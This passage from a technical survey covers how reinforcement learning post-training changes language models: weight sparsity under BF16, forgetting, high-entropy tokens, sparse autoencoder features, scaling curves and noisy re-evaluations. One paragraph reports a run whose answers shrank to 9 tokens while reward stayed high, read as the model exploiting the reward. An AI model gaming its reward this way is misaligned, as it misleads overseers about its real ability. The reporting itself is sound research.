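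### Updates too small to store

In BF16, the usual 16-bit format for weights, the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. Near 0.02 the gap is about 0.00012, and near 0.001 it is about 0.000008. With a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, one update typically moves a weight by at most about 0.000001. Because BF16 rounds to the nearest number, a weight of 0.02 needs about 60 updates in the same direction before its stored value changes, while a weight of 0.001 needs about 4. This assumes that the trainer adds up small changes at higher precision, since otherwise neither weight would change.

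Mukherjee and colleagues treated a weight as unchanged if it differed by less than 0.00001, which misses real changes to very small weights. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a threshold that scales with each weight's size, and found that reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for fine-tuning.

| Starting model | Training | Weights unchanged |
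|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | Fine-tuning, mathematics | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | GRPO, mathematics | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GRPO, mathematics | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | ProRL, second version | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | GRPO, mathematics | 91.7% |

When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the previously unchanged weights changed. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained in a 32-bit format instead and got the same performance, with every weight changed. So reinforcement learning does produce updates for most weights, but many are too small to change a value stored in BF16. The higher score of a released BF16 model still comes entirely from the weights that did change.

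### Where the changes land

Zhu and colleagues argue that number formats are only half of the explanation. They compared five models that different teams had trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model using different data and algorithms. In one layer, 55% to 60% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance.

Their explanation concerns directions. A weight matrix stretches some combinations of its inputs much more than others, and the ones it stretches most are its principal directions. Changes along these directions tend to alter the model's behaviour sharply, which mathematicians describe as high curvature. Moving the weights a distance $d$ along a direction with curvature $\mu$ changes the output distribution by a KL divergence of about $\mu d^2/2$. If one update may change the outputs by at most $K$, then

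$$d \le \sqrt{2K/\mu}$$

The bound allows a move ten times as long in a direction with a hundredth of the curvature, but it does not show that the gradient points in such flat directions.

The measurements fit the theory. Reinforcement learning barely rotated the principal directions, while fine-tuning rotated them much more, even in two 14-billion-parameter models with similar mathematics scores. Zhu and colleagues also rearranged the weights in two layers of a 4-billion-parameter model without changing what the model computes. After training, the overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance in those two layers but stayed high in the others. When they updated only the half of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's weights most important to the principal directions, the model learned more slowly and reached lower accuracy. Updating about 70% of the weights, chosen to avoid those directions, nearly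 matched full training.

These tests do not fully separate the direction of the updates from the effect of BF16 storage. The weights that dominate the principal directions tend to be large, and BF16 hides small changes to large weights. Runs from the same starting model have the same large weights, which could produce part of the overlap. Rearranging a layer changes which weights are large, so that test has the same problem. The rotation measurements avoid it, but a small total change rotates the principal directions very little whatever its direction. Repeating the experiments in a 32-bit format, with updates of equal total size, would be a stronger test.

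### Why a model's own samples keep it close to its starting point

To test whether the KL penalty and a limit on gradient size kept the changes small, Mukherjee and colleagues removed both. Without them, 68.8% of weights stayed the same, compared with 69.8% with them. The source of the training text mattered far more. Fine-tuning a Qwen model on its own correct answers left 91.2% of weights unchanged, while training a Llama model on preferences between unfamiliar answers left only 6.8% unchanged.

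Shenfeld and colleagues explain why a model's own samples have this effect. In the earlier example, the model picks strategy A half the time, B a tenth of the time and C otherwise, and only C gives wrong answers. Many distributions over the three strategies reach perfect accuracy, but some are closer to the starting distribution than others.

| Trained model's choice | KL divergence from the start |
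|---|---|
| A 83%, B 17% | 0.51 |
| Always A | 0.69 |
| A 50%, B 50% | 0.80 |
| Always B | 2.30 |

In the first row, the wrong answers are gone and A is still five times as common as B. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that removing wrong answers this way always gives the perfect distribution closest to the original model, and that the policy gradient converges to it under idealised conditions. The earlier calculation showed that the ordinary gradient favours A, so a real run may end nearer the second row. Fine-tuning moves the model toward whatever answers its examples contain. If their writer always used B, the model has to move more than four times the minimum distance.

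They call this preference for nearby solutions *RL's Razor* and link it to forgetting. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, using reinforcement learning and fine-tuning with dozens of settings for each and no KL penalty. For the same gain on the new task, reinforcement learning left scores on unrelated tests nearly unchanged, while fine-tuning lowered them substantially.

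One experiment tested what governs forgetting, using a network small enough to train to completion many times. The network first learned to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing. It was then trained to tell even digits from odd ones, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an image of an even digit. The KL divergence from the starting model, measured only on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of weight change. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

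A further test on the digits gives stronger evidence than these correlations. The researchers calculated which distribution of fully correct answers was closest to the starting model's and fine-tuned the network on it. The network forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning, so the distribution a model learns matters more than the training algorithm. On the chemistry questions, they compared two methods that sampled answers from the current model with two that used stored answers. Both sampling methods stayed closer to the starting model, whether or not they penalised wrong answers.

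A model can stay close and still lose coverage. In the example, always choosing A adds only 0.18 to the minimum distance, yet it eliminates B. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test the largest models or runs with policy lag, and in Cheng's experiments, training on mathematics had mixed effects on other subjects.

### Training on the uncertain tokens

Small changes in the weights matter only if they alter which tokens the model generates. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared the next-token probabilities of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning, using answers that the trained versions generated for AIME problems. DAPO left the probabilities almost unchanged at more than 83% of positions, and SimpleRL, a more restrictive recipe, did so at more than 98%. The differences were largest near the start of an answer and rose slightly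 again at the end. Most of the changes shifted probability between tokens that were already plausible under the starting model.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, tested which tokens a model needs to train on by running DAPO on three Qwen3 models with only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. These are often words such as "however" or "suppose", where the reasoning can branch. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

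| Model size | All tokens | Top 20% by entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| 14 billion | 61.4% | 64.4% |
| 32 billion | 66.6% | 70.7% |

Training the 8-billion-parameter model on the other 80% of tokens made it much worse than ordinary training did.

Part of this result follows from the policy gradient. When a model samples a token with probability $p$, the gradient with respect to that token's score is proportional to $1-p$. In a sample of a million tokens from a Qwen model, more than half had an entropy below 0.01, which corresponds to a top probability of about 0.999. Such a token usually has a gradient about 500 times smaller than a token with probability 0.5, so leaving it out barely changes the update. These small gradients don't explain why the larger models improved. Wang and colleagues suggest that the selected tokens preserve exploration, and entropy did stay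 higher in those runs. Their only test outside the Qwen family used a Llama model that scored so low with either method that they consider the test less convincing.

After 1,360 steps, 87% of the positions with the highest entropy were still the same as in the starting model, which suggests that training mostly keeps the existing pattern of confidence. But *Sparse but Critical* found that DAPO also overturned some of the starting model's confident predictions. This can happen even when training uses only the uncertain 20% of tokens, because updates at those tokens change weights that all tokens share.

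### Swapping single tokens

A more direct test leaves both models unchanged and combines their tokens during generation. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran this test on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and a version of it trained with GRPO. At each position, they compared the two models' most likely tokens. If these differed, they inserted the trained model's token. Otherwise, they sampled from the starting model as usual. Only about 4% of the tokens came from the trained model. The table shows accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts at each.

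| What the starting model did | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Wrote the whole answer itself | 10.0% |
| Began with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Began with "Alright, I" | 11.6% |
| Began with "Alright", used its own top token where the models differed | 14.7% |
| Used the trained model's top token where the models differed | 18.4% |
| Inserted "Wait" by a fixed rule | 4.5% |
| *Trained model, for comparison* | 19.3% |

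Swapping tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain. *Sparse but Critical* reports similar results for swaps in both directions. A small number of the starting model's tokens was enough to lower a trained model's accuracy to the starting level.

The high recovery is less surprising given how the mixture works. It takes the trained model's choice wherever the two models disagree, so if both always wrote their top token, it would reproduce the trained model's answer exactly. The experiment differs from this case only in the randomness at positions where the models agree. The mixed answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so 4% is still about 250 tokens per answer.

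The other rows give more detail on what training added. "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the gain by itself, but adding "I" halved the benefit, so the exact share is uncertain. The starting model's own top tokens at the same positions helped much less than the trained model's, so being more decisive is not enough. Imitating the trained model's visible habits is not enough either. It wrote "Wait" about six times per answer, but inserting the word by rule cut accuracy by more than half. In successful answers to problems that the starting model had failed 16 times, three-quarters of the swaps were ordinary changes of wording. The value of the trained model's choices seems to depend heavily on context, and nobody has reduced those choices to a rule.

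The mixture also kept more variety. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 67.5% of them, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the starting model. Its lead over the trained model is unlikely to be due to chance, but its lead over the starting model could be. The accuracy gain therefore does not require losing as much diversity as the trained model did, which is relevant to the dispute over pass@k. However, the mixture requires running two models at once.

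### Features that reinforcement learning strengthens

Researchers can also look at a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing and generating text. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns to express these activations as a combination of a few features from a set of thousands. Many of these features correspond to something recognisable. Autoencoders trained separately on two checkpoints number their features differently, which makes the checkpoints hard to compare. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* by training one autoencoder on activations from all 13 checkpoints of a GRPO run with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

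Only about ten features changed substantially. Those that strengthened responded to arithmetic operators, the marks around formulas and breaks between steps, while several that weakened responded to the people, objects and units in a problem. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 of 600 training steps.

Du and colleagues then added the strengthened features directly to the starting model's activations. They graded the answers both strictly, requiring the correct format, and leniently, accepting a correct answer in any format.

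| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Answers in the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| With strengthened features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Short training had mainly taught the model to present answers in a form the grader accepts, and adding the features had the same effect. (According to the paper's abstract, adding the features recovers about 80% of the gain, but these scores imply that it recovers all of it.) After another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, the model had improved in more than formatting, and its lenient accuracy was 40.8%.

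For reasoning itself, the intervention mostly failed. The researchers identified a set of features that the trained model needs for arithmetic. Removing them lowered its accuracy on grade-school problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features had almost no effect. But setting the arithmetic features to a high level in the starting model was not enough to reproduce the gain from reinforcement learning. It raised accuracy by only 6 points, compared with about 34 from training. The trained model kept these features active throughout an answer, but they faded in the starting model.

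In a separate test with a Qwen mathematics model, Du and colleagues found 29 grade-school problems that the model, when always choosing its most likely token, got wrong before training but right after it. The starting model solved each of the 29 at least once in 64 random attempts. It was right in 23.5% of single attempts, so these problems were not at the limit of its ability, and the result is weak evidence about harder ones. Similarly, showing an untrained model a few worked examples raised its score on grade-school problems from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost the 76.0% that reinforcement learning achieved. On MATH-500, the examples produced only about a third of the gain from reinforcement learning.

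The features also left 52% of the variation in the activations unexplained, so training may have changed things the autoencoder could not represent. The evidence that these features affect behaviour comes only from the smallest of the three model sizes studied.

### Can these measurements predict a collapse?

None of these studies predicted a collapse before it happened. The closest evidence comes from Zhu and colleagues, who compared two ways of training small add-on matrices while freezing the original weights. The usual method, LoRA, starts the add-ons from values that leave the model unchanged. A variant called PiSSA starts them along the principal directions. Over 200 steps, PiSSA brought no clear gain, and at higher learning rates it often collapsed earlier than LoRA. This supports the idea that pushing a model along its principal directions is dangerous. But the same learning rate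 can change the model by different amounts under the two methods, so differences in step size may also be responsible.

Feature measurements have helped diagnose a collapse after the fact. In one of Du's runs, answers to the training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9 while the reward stayed high. The same model still wrote answers of normal length on other tests, and its arithmetic features remained stable. The researchers interpret this as the model exploiting the reward rather than losing ability in general. The model may have memorised the training answers.

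KL divergence predicts forgetting well but is a poor warning sign of other failures. In Zhong's mismatch experiments, an estimate of the divergence over single updates missed the early decline. Shenfeld's measure covers the whole distance from the starting model, but that distance can also grow because the model is learning something useful.

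## Records of large training runs and the scaling curves fitted to them

Measurements inside small models have not predicted a collapse, and training runs on the largest models cost too much to repeat just to learn why one failed. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) cites an estimate that reinforcement learning and other post-training grew from 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026. Outsiders have to rely on developers' reports and, since October 2025, on curves that relate a model's score to the computing used to train it.

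### What developers disclose

*From RL Papers to Framework Code* (2026) reviews the technical reports of 13 open-weight models with at least 100 billion parameters, from DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 to Ling and Ring 2.6 in June 2026. It lists the stability methods each team used and those it tried and dropped. It also counts training failures that people reported to seven open-source frameworks. In 23 reports of collapse or divergence, nobody named a cause. Another 12 concerned the mismatch between sampling and training software, and none concerned entropy collapse. A user who sees only a falling reward would file a report of the first kind whatever the cause, so these counts are poor evidence of how common each cause is.

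Two problems that DeepSeek reported for R1, mixed languages and a misleading helpfulness reward, came from what the rewards measured or left out. Training MiniMax-M1, another large reasoning model, ran into a numerical problem. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the sampler and the trainer computed different token probabilities, with the mismatch arising especially in the model's last layer, which produces those probabilities. MiniMax switched that layer to 32-bit numbers in both programs. Khatri's team later tested the same change in its own runs, so this fix has outside support that most others lack. The reports on Magistral and Kimi k1.5 describe their recipes without extensive experiments comparing each choice with the alternatives.

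*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) warns against crediting a gain to the training algorithm just because it is the part a report describes best. Teams that use similar algorithms may have different problems, graders and starting models. Disclosure is also selective, since a team can describe the faults it solved and leave out the rest. Most accounts cover only one run, so they can't show whether a fault would have gone away without the fix. Recent recipes make it harder still to trace a result to its cause. According to Lambert, the developers of MiMo-V2-Flash, DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra trained several specialist models and then taught one model to imitate them, so the released model's score doesn't come from any one reinforcement learning run.

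Khatri and colleagues compared four published recipes more fairly by running versions of them on the same 8-billion-parameter model and the same mathematics problems. The version of DeepSeek's recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour), while MiniMax's remained stable and followed its predicted course. But the DeepSeek version used a clipping range of 0.2, whereas DeepSeek had used 10 in the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, so the instability is weak evidence about DeepSeek's own run.

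### Cut-off responses as a warning sign

In Khatri's experiments, instability often came with truncation, where a response reaches the length limit before the model has finished. Runs with 768 responses per update typically became unstable once 10–15% of responses were truncated, and they did not recover without intervention. The team's final recipe, ScaleRL, kept truncation below 5% for more than 90% of training on the 8-billion-parameter model.

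Truncated responses shrink the useful part of each batch, which would make updates noisier. A run with 2,048 responses per update stayed stable even when truncation approached 7%, which fits this explanation. But the team didn't vary truncation alone. A model that is already failing may start writing overly long responses, so truncation could be a result of the instability as well as a cause.

Several runs with GSPO, which gives each response a single importance ratio, diverged partway through for no visible reason. The team looked for a programming error and found none. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint fixed the 8-billion-parameter runs but not those with Llama-4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model. GSPO had been stable in Dong's mismatch experiments, but that stability does not carry over to every model and setting.

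### The log-sigmoid law

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for a way to predict long runs from short ones. They described the pass rate $R$ on held-out problems after $C$ GPU-hours with the formula

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the starting pass rate, and $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches as compute $C$ increases without limit. At $C_{\text{mid}}$ the model has made half of the total gain. The exponent $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. The curve is called a *log-sigmoid* because it is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of $C$.

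Every 100 steps, the team sampled 16 answers to each of 1,000 held-out problems. It usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit, because scores rose almost linearly at first and less stable runs often behaved erratically.

The next table compares two ScaleRL runs that differ in batch size. For 768 responses per update, the fitted values are $A=0.610$, $B=1.92$ and $C_{\text{mid}}=2{,}542$. For 2,048 responses, they are $A=0.645$, $B=1.70$ and $C_{\text{mid}}=10{,}909$. The comparison assumes that both runs start from a pass rate of 30%.

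| GPU-hours | 768 responses per update | 2,048 responses per update |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 51.8% | 35.3% |
| 8,000 | 57.9% | 42.8% |
| 16,000 | 60.1% | 52.7% |
| 32,000 | 60.8% | 59.7% |
| 50,000 | 60.9% | 62.1% |
| 100,000 | 61.0% | 63.7% |

At 16,000 GPU-hours the smaller batch leads by more than 7 points, so a team that stopped there would choose it. On the fitted curves, the larger batch overtakes it at about 38,000 GPU-hours. Comparing methods by their early scores can therefore lead a team to choose the wrong one, which is the practical reason for fitting a curve.

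In the most ambitious test, which used the larger batch, the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, continued training to 100,000 and found that the scores stayed close to the forecast. Doubling the computing was only a modest test of the forecast, because the fitted curve had covered 93% of its total gain at 50,000 GPU-hours and reached 98% at 100,000. The forecast also depended on choosing a suitable formula. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, predicted an eventual pass rate of 100% from the same data.

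### What raises the ceiling and what only saves time

Khatri's team first changed one feature at a time in a simple baseline. Using 32-bit numbers in the last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. Replacing DAPO's objective with GSPO or with CISPO, which keeps the gradients of clipped tokens, also raised the ceiling substantially. Different ways of scaling the advantages made little difference. PipelineRL, which sends new weights to the sampler even partway through a response, mainly helped the model approach its ceiling sooner.

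They then combined the best choices into ScaleRL and reversed them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. This time, almost every version had the same ceiling, within the 2-point margin the team had estimated from three repeated runs. Going back to DAPO's objective lowered $B$ from 2.01 to 1.77 but left the ceiling about the same. The 32-bit layer made little difference in the 8-billion-parameter model, though it still helped Scout.

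The two sets of results are compatible if several features protect against the same instability, so that removing any one of them does little harm while the others remain. The early ceilings are less certain than the later ones. The baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, so its 52% ceiling is the limit of a fitted curve that the run stopped following. With the 32-bit layer, a run lasted until about 6,000 GPU-hours. The 32-bit layer may have raised the measured ceiling largely by keeping the run stable for longer.

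Scaling up the final recipe had clearer effects. The ceiling rose from 61% to 64.5% with either the larger batch or a longer response limit, and to 71% with Scout. Runs with the two batch sizes had nearly identical entropy at each step, but the larger batch did much better on separate tests, so entropy did not explain its benefit.

### Smooth curves from runs that survived

The log-sigmoid formula cannot describe a collapse, because the predicted score rises with every additional GPU-hour as long as $A$ is above $R_0$ and $B$ is positive. A fitted curve therefore predicts how well a run will do if it does not collapse.

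Khatri's team limited its first experiments to 3,500–4,000 GPU-hours, partly because some designs failed beyond that point, and extended only the designs that proved stable. This is a sensible way to develop a recipe, but it means the long runs with accurate forecasts used designs already selected for stability. If a method collapses in 4 of 10 runs and the other 6 end within 2 points of the forecast, the curve accurately predicts the runs that finish, but the method still has a 40% failure rate. A developer needs to know both the forecast error and the failure rate, and three successful repetitions are too few to estimate the failure rate. If the true rate were 30%, three runs in a row would still succeed about a third of the time.

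The curve also describes a mean over 1,000 problems, so it can keep rising while coverage falls.

### A straight line instead of a curve

Many runs end long before the score levels off. For these, researchers often use a simpler *log-linear* law, in which every doubling of computing adds the same number of points:

$$R(C)=R_{\text{ref}}+b\,\ln(C/C_{\text{ref}})$$

$R_{\text{ref}}$ is the score at a chosen amount of compute $C_{\text{ref}}$, and $b$ is the slope. The line approximates the middle of the S-shaped curve, where the curve is steepest and its slope is $(A-R_0)B/4$.

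In the small-batch example, the pass rate at the midpoint is 45.5%, and the slope there is 10.3 points per doubling. After one doubling, the line predicts 55.8% and the curve predicts 54.5%. After two, the line predicts 66.1%, which is above the curve's ceiling of 61%, while the curve predicts 59.0%. The two formulas can therefore give similar values on the data used for fitting but very different forecasts.

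In October 2026, Cheng and colleagues compared the two laws on the two Qwen runs from their study of coverage, one trained on mathematics and the other on mathematics and programming. They fitted both laws to the first 200 steps and continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the GPU-hours. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for the average over all tests, but less reliable for LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and ACPBench, a planning test. This is a harder trial than Khatri's, which used held-out problems from the training collection.

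The mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run began to level off and followed the S-shaped curve on most tests, so neither law fit better overall. Cheng's team also proved that, in its model of strategy selection, both laws fit well over a short enough stretch of training. This explains why a good fit alone is not enough to tell which law will hold later.

The fitted ceilings were much less certain than the short-term forecasts. For the mixed run on LiveCodeBench, the estimated ceiling was 48.5% when the team measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when it counted training steps. The actual score at step 200 was 36.7%. For the mathematics run on MATH-500, the estimated ceiling was 100%, the highest value the fit allowed. Cheng and colleagues caution against reading such numbers as long-run limits.

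It is also uncertain whether either law holds for agents. Khatri's and Cheng's runs trained models on single answers, so failures that develop over many turns could not occur in them. By comparison, the median software-engineering rollout in the Microsoft AI data included in Lambert's slides took 93 minutes and 249 turns.

### Pretraining as a predictor

The curves so far start from a fixed model. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, asked how the starting model affects the curve. They used chess because they could control everything the models had learned. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and applied GRPO to chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution. The team tested 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement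 learning, using four model sizes, and fitted

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{C}{C_{\text{ref}}}\right)$$

Here $L$ is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts moves in unseen games. The function $f$ converts $L$ into an expected score at the reference amount of compute. The slope $g$ depends on the number of parameters $N$ and, more strongly, on the number of pretraining tokens $T$.

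Models with lower loss tended to score higher after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between loss and score was −0.93 at the smallest reference compute level and −0.99 at the largest. Loss predicted these scores better than it predicted scores just before reinforcement learning. Models that had seen more tokens also improved faster, with a correlation of 0.84 between the slope and the logarithm of the token count.

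For the 20-million-parameter model, the share of the budget for reinforcement learning that maximized pass@1 rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. For the larger models, pass@16 barely changed during reinforcement learning, and further pretraining often improved it more. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes brought a correct move with a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also raised the probability of wrong moves that the model already preferred.

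The team found the same pattern in mathematics with 14 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter language model. This check is weaker than the chess experiments because all the checkpoints came from one pretraining run. Loss fell as the number of tokens grew, so the effects of loss and token count cannot be separated. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) uses pretraining compute to estimate the score a model can reach after any kind of post-training.

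Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning also affects the final score. In *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) fitted the log-sigmoid law to runs with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They estimated that reinforcement learning alone could reach at most 74.3 points. Fine-tuning on up to 889,000 worked solutions reached 76.9, and reinforcement learning after that raised the score further. They recommend switching to reinforcement learning when the fine-tuning loss on held-out solutions has levelled off or only just begun to rise.

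This advice seems to conflict with Aphale and Liu's finding that longer fine-tuning can ruin later reinforcement learning. But they trained their models on the same 5,000 problems up to 5.8 times, while Ding used far more examples. The variety of examples may matter more than the length of fine-tuning, though the models and tasks also differed.

### Reproducing failures on smaller models

These curves don't help an engineer find the fault in a failed run, and repeating the run to test each possible fault may tie up hundreds of processors. *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, August 2026) proposes testing suspected faults on a *proxy model*, a copy of a mixture-of-experts model with many of its experts removed.

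The team had worked on large runs on Huawei's Ascend processors, where typical faults included badly synchronised weights, rounding differences, wrong expert choices and poor optimisation settings. To keep the proxy model sensitive to such faults, the team grouped experts that had similar router weights, often worked on the same tokens and received similar inputs. It kept only the most frequently used expert from each group and did not retrain the pruned model.

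This cut the number of experts per layer in DeepSeek-V3.2 from 256 to 16 and the number of processors from 512 to 64. A training step took 12 minutes instead of 50, so the processor-hours per step fell by a factor of 33. But accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 95.0% to 58.5%. For a proxy of Qwen3-30B-A3B that kept 48 of 128 experts, accuracy fell from 93.5% to 48.0%.

Wang and colleagues then introduced two faults into the Qwen model and its 48-expert proxy. The first reduced the precision of a number used to calculate the sampler's token probabilities. In both models, this shifted the mismatch between sampler and trainer and raised the KL divergence, although by different amounts. The second fault switched off weight updates, and the reward largely stopped improving in both models. The second test is easy to pass because no model can learn without updates.

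The precision test is more informative, but a simpler proxy that kept only the most frequently used experts also reproduced that fault. The more elaborate method of selecting experts preserved more of the model's ability, but it was not shown to be better for diagnosis. A proxy made by merging experts could not train stably, so the method of shrinking a model can itself cause failures.

Because the team introduced both faults deliberately, the tests do not show whether a proxy would reproduce a collapse that develops by itself over hundreds of steps. Removing experts may also change how often rounding errors alter which experts are selected. If a suspected fault causes the same symptoms in the proxy, engineers have a good reason to check for it in the full model, but a proxy run without those symptoms does not rule it out.

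## Re-evaluations and repeated runs: which reported gains survive

Few teams can afford to repeat a large training run, but anyone can download a released model and test it again. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested nine models with about 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Developers had tested such models in very different ways. Some sampled one answer per question and others 64, length limits ranged from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens, and they used at least seven evaluation programs.

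The team tested all nine models with the same software on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 (another competition, with 40 questions) and MATH-500, changing one condition at a time. One of these conditions was temperature, which controls how often the sampler picks unlikely tokens.

| What changed between tests of the same model | Largest reported difference in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random seed, AIME 2024 | 15 points |
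| Random seed, AMC 2023 | 13 points |
| Temperature | 15 points |
| Top-p limit | 8 points |
| Computing cluster, AIME 2024 | 8 points |

Many of the gains that developers had reported were smaller than this variation. Developers made several of the models by applying reinforcement learning to the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. On AIME 2024, these models' improvements all fell within the range of scores that the starting model got across repeated tests. Hochlehnert and colleagues found little or no statistically significant gain from reinforcement learning on such models. The OpenRS models, for instance, had looked promising in the original report, but their gains did not hold up in repeated tests.

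A gain inside that range may still be real, since averaging over many tests can reveal differences that a single test doesn't show. The seeds here fixed only the sampling of answers, so the result applies to the particular models that were released. Another training run with the same method might have done better or worse.

Reinforcement learning improved models more when they had not already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. It improved Qwen2.5-Math base models, but many of the resulting models still scored below Qwen's own instruction-tuned versions. Open-Reasoner-Zero was an exception and was consistently competitive. Scores of models trained with reinforcement learning dropped markedly on the newer AIME 2025, while gains from fine-tuning on worked solutions carried over more reliably.

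### Starting scores that were too low

A gain is the difference between two scores, so an error in the starting score matters as much as one in the final score. Chandak and colleagues examined seven widely shared papers from 2025, including *Spurious Rewards*, the work on training with a single example, and three papers on rewarding a model's own confidence. They compared each starting score with Qwen's official figures or with Hochlehnert's measurements. Most of the papers had reported much lower starting scores than these, and in several cases the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when properly tested.

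For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, Shao's team started from 49.4%, while the standardised evaluation gave 64.3%. The choice changes the size of every gain.

| Reward in *Spurious Rewards* | Score after training | Gain over 49.4% | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 78.5% | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| One example | 75.4% | 26.0 | 11.1 |
| Random | 70.8% | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Format | 63.2% | 13.8 | −1.1 |

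Measured from the higher starting score, the gain from rewarding correct answers shrinks to about half, the gain from random rewards shrinks to less than a third, and the gain from the format reward disappears. But the last column compares scores from two different test procedures. If the better procedure would also have raised the trained models' scores, the true gains are larger than the column suggests. Testing the original and trained models with the same program would settle this, but Chandak and colleagues knew of no released weights for the trained models. Their comparison shows that the published evidence was too weak for the claims, but it doesn't show that training did nothing.

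Another mismatch is that Qwen's official scores come from prompts with a few worked examples, while some of the trained models answered without any. Chandak and colleagues concede that this is not fully fair, but argue that training said to improve reasoning should at least beat adding a few examples to the prompt, which requires no training. Du's experiments support that baseline, since worked examples alone nearly matched reinforcement learning on grade-school problems.

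Test settings can reverse a result. In Verma (2026), *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a trained 14-billion-parameter model beat its starting model by 16.7 points when both always chose the most likely token. With thinking mode switched on, the trained model was 23.6 points behind, averaged over four seeds. In another test, a 512-token limit made a model look broken because it cut off the reasoning before the answer. With a 2,048-token limit, no thinking mode and a stricter answer check, the model scored 90.5% and its starting model 89.5%. Each was tested on 200 questions, so the standard error of the difference is about 3 points and the one-point gain could easily be chance.

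### What a 30-question test can resolve

If a model answers each of $n$ questions once and is right half the time, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{n}}$$

For the 30 questions of AIME, this is 9.1 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about 18 points in either direction. The calculation treats the questions as a random sample of possible AIME questions, so it combines the luck of sampling answers with the luck of which questions are on the test. More answers per question reduce only the luck of sampling. If the model solves question $q$ with probability $p_q$ and gives $K$ answers to each question, then

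$$\text{SE}^2=\frac{\text{Var}(p_q)}{n}+\frac{\text{mean}\,[\,p_q(1-p_q)\,]}{nK}$$

Suppose the model solves half of the 30 questions 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. The choice of questions then contributes a standard error of 5.5 points, and sampling contributes 7.3 points with one answer per question. With 64 answers per question, sampling contributes only 0.9 points, but the total standard error is still 5.6. When two models take the same test, much of the error from the choice of questions cancels out of the difference between their scores. That error must be counted again if a developer claims that the higher-scoring model is better at competition mathematics in general.

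Hochlehnert and colleagues report a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points between seeds. Independent answers to 30 questions can't produce a standard deviation above 9.1 points, so the 15 points are probably the gap between the best and worst of their 20 tests. That gap would correspond to a standard deviation of about 4 points. They recommend averaging at least 10 tests, and an average of 10 would have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points.

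The largest gains far exceed this noise. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 62-point rise on AIME would be about six standard errors even if the model had answered each question only once.

### Picking the best checkpoint

Developers save many checkpoints during a run and often report the one with the highest score, which makes noise look like a gain. Suppose ten checkpoints are all as good as the model in the example. The highest-scoring one will score, on average, about 11 points above its true level with one answer per question and about 1.4 points above it with 64.

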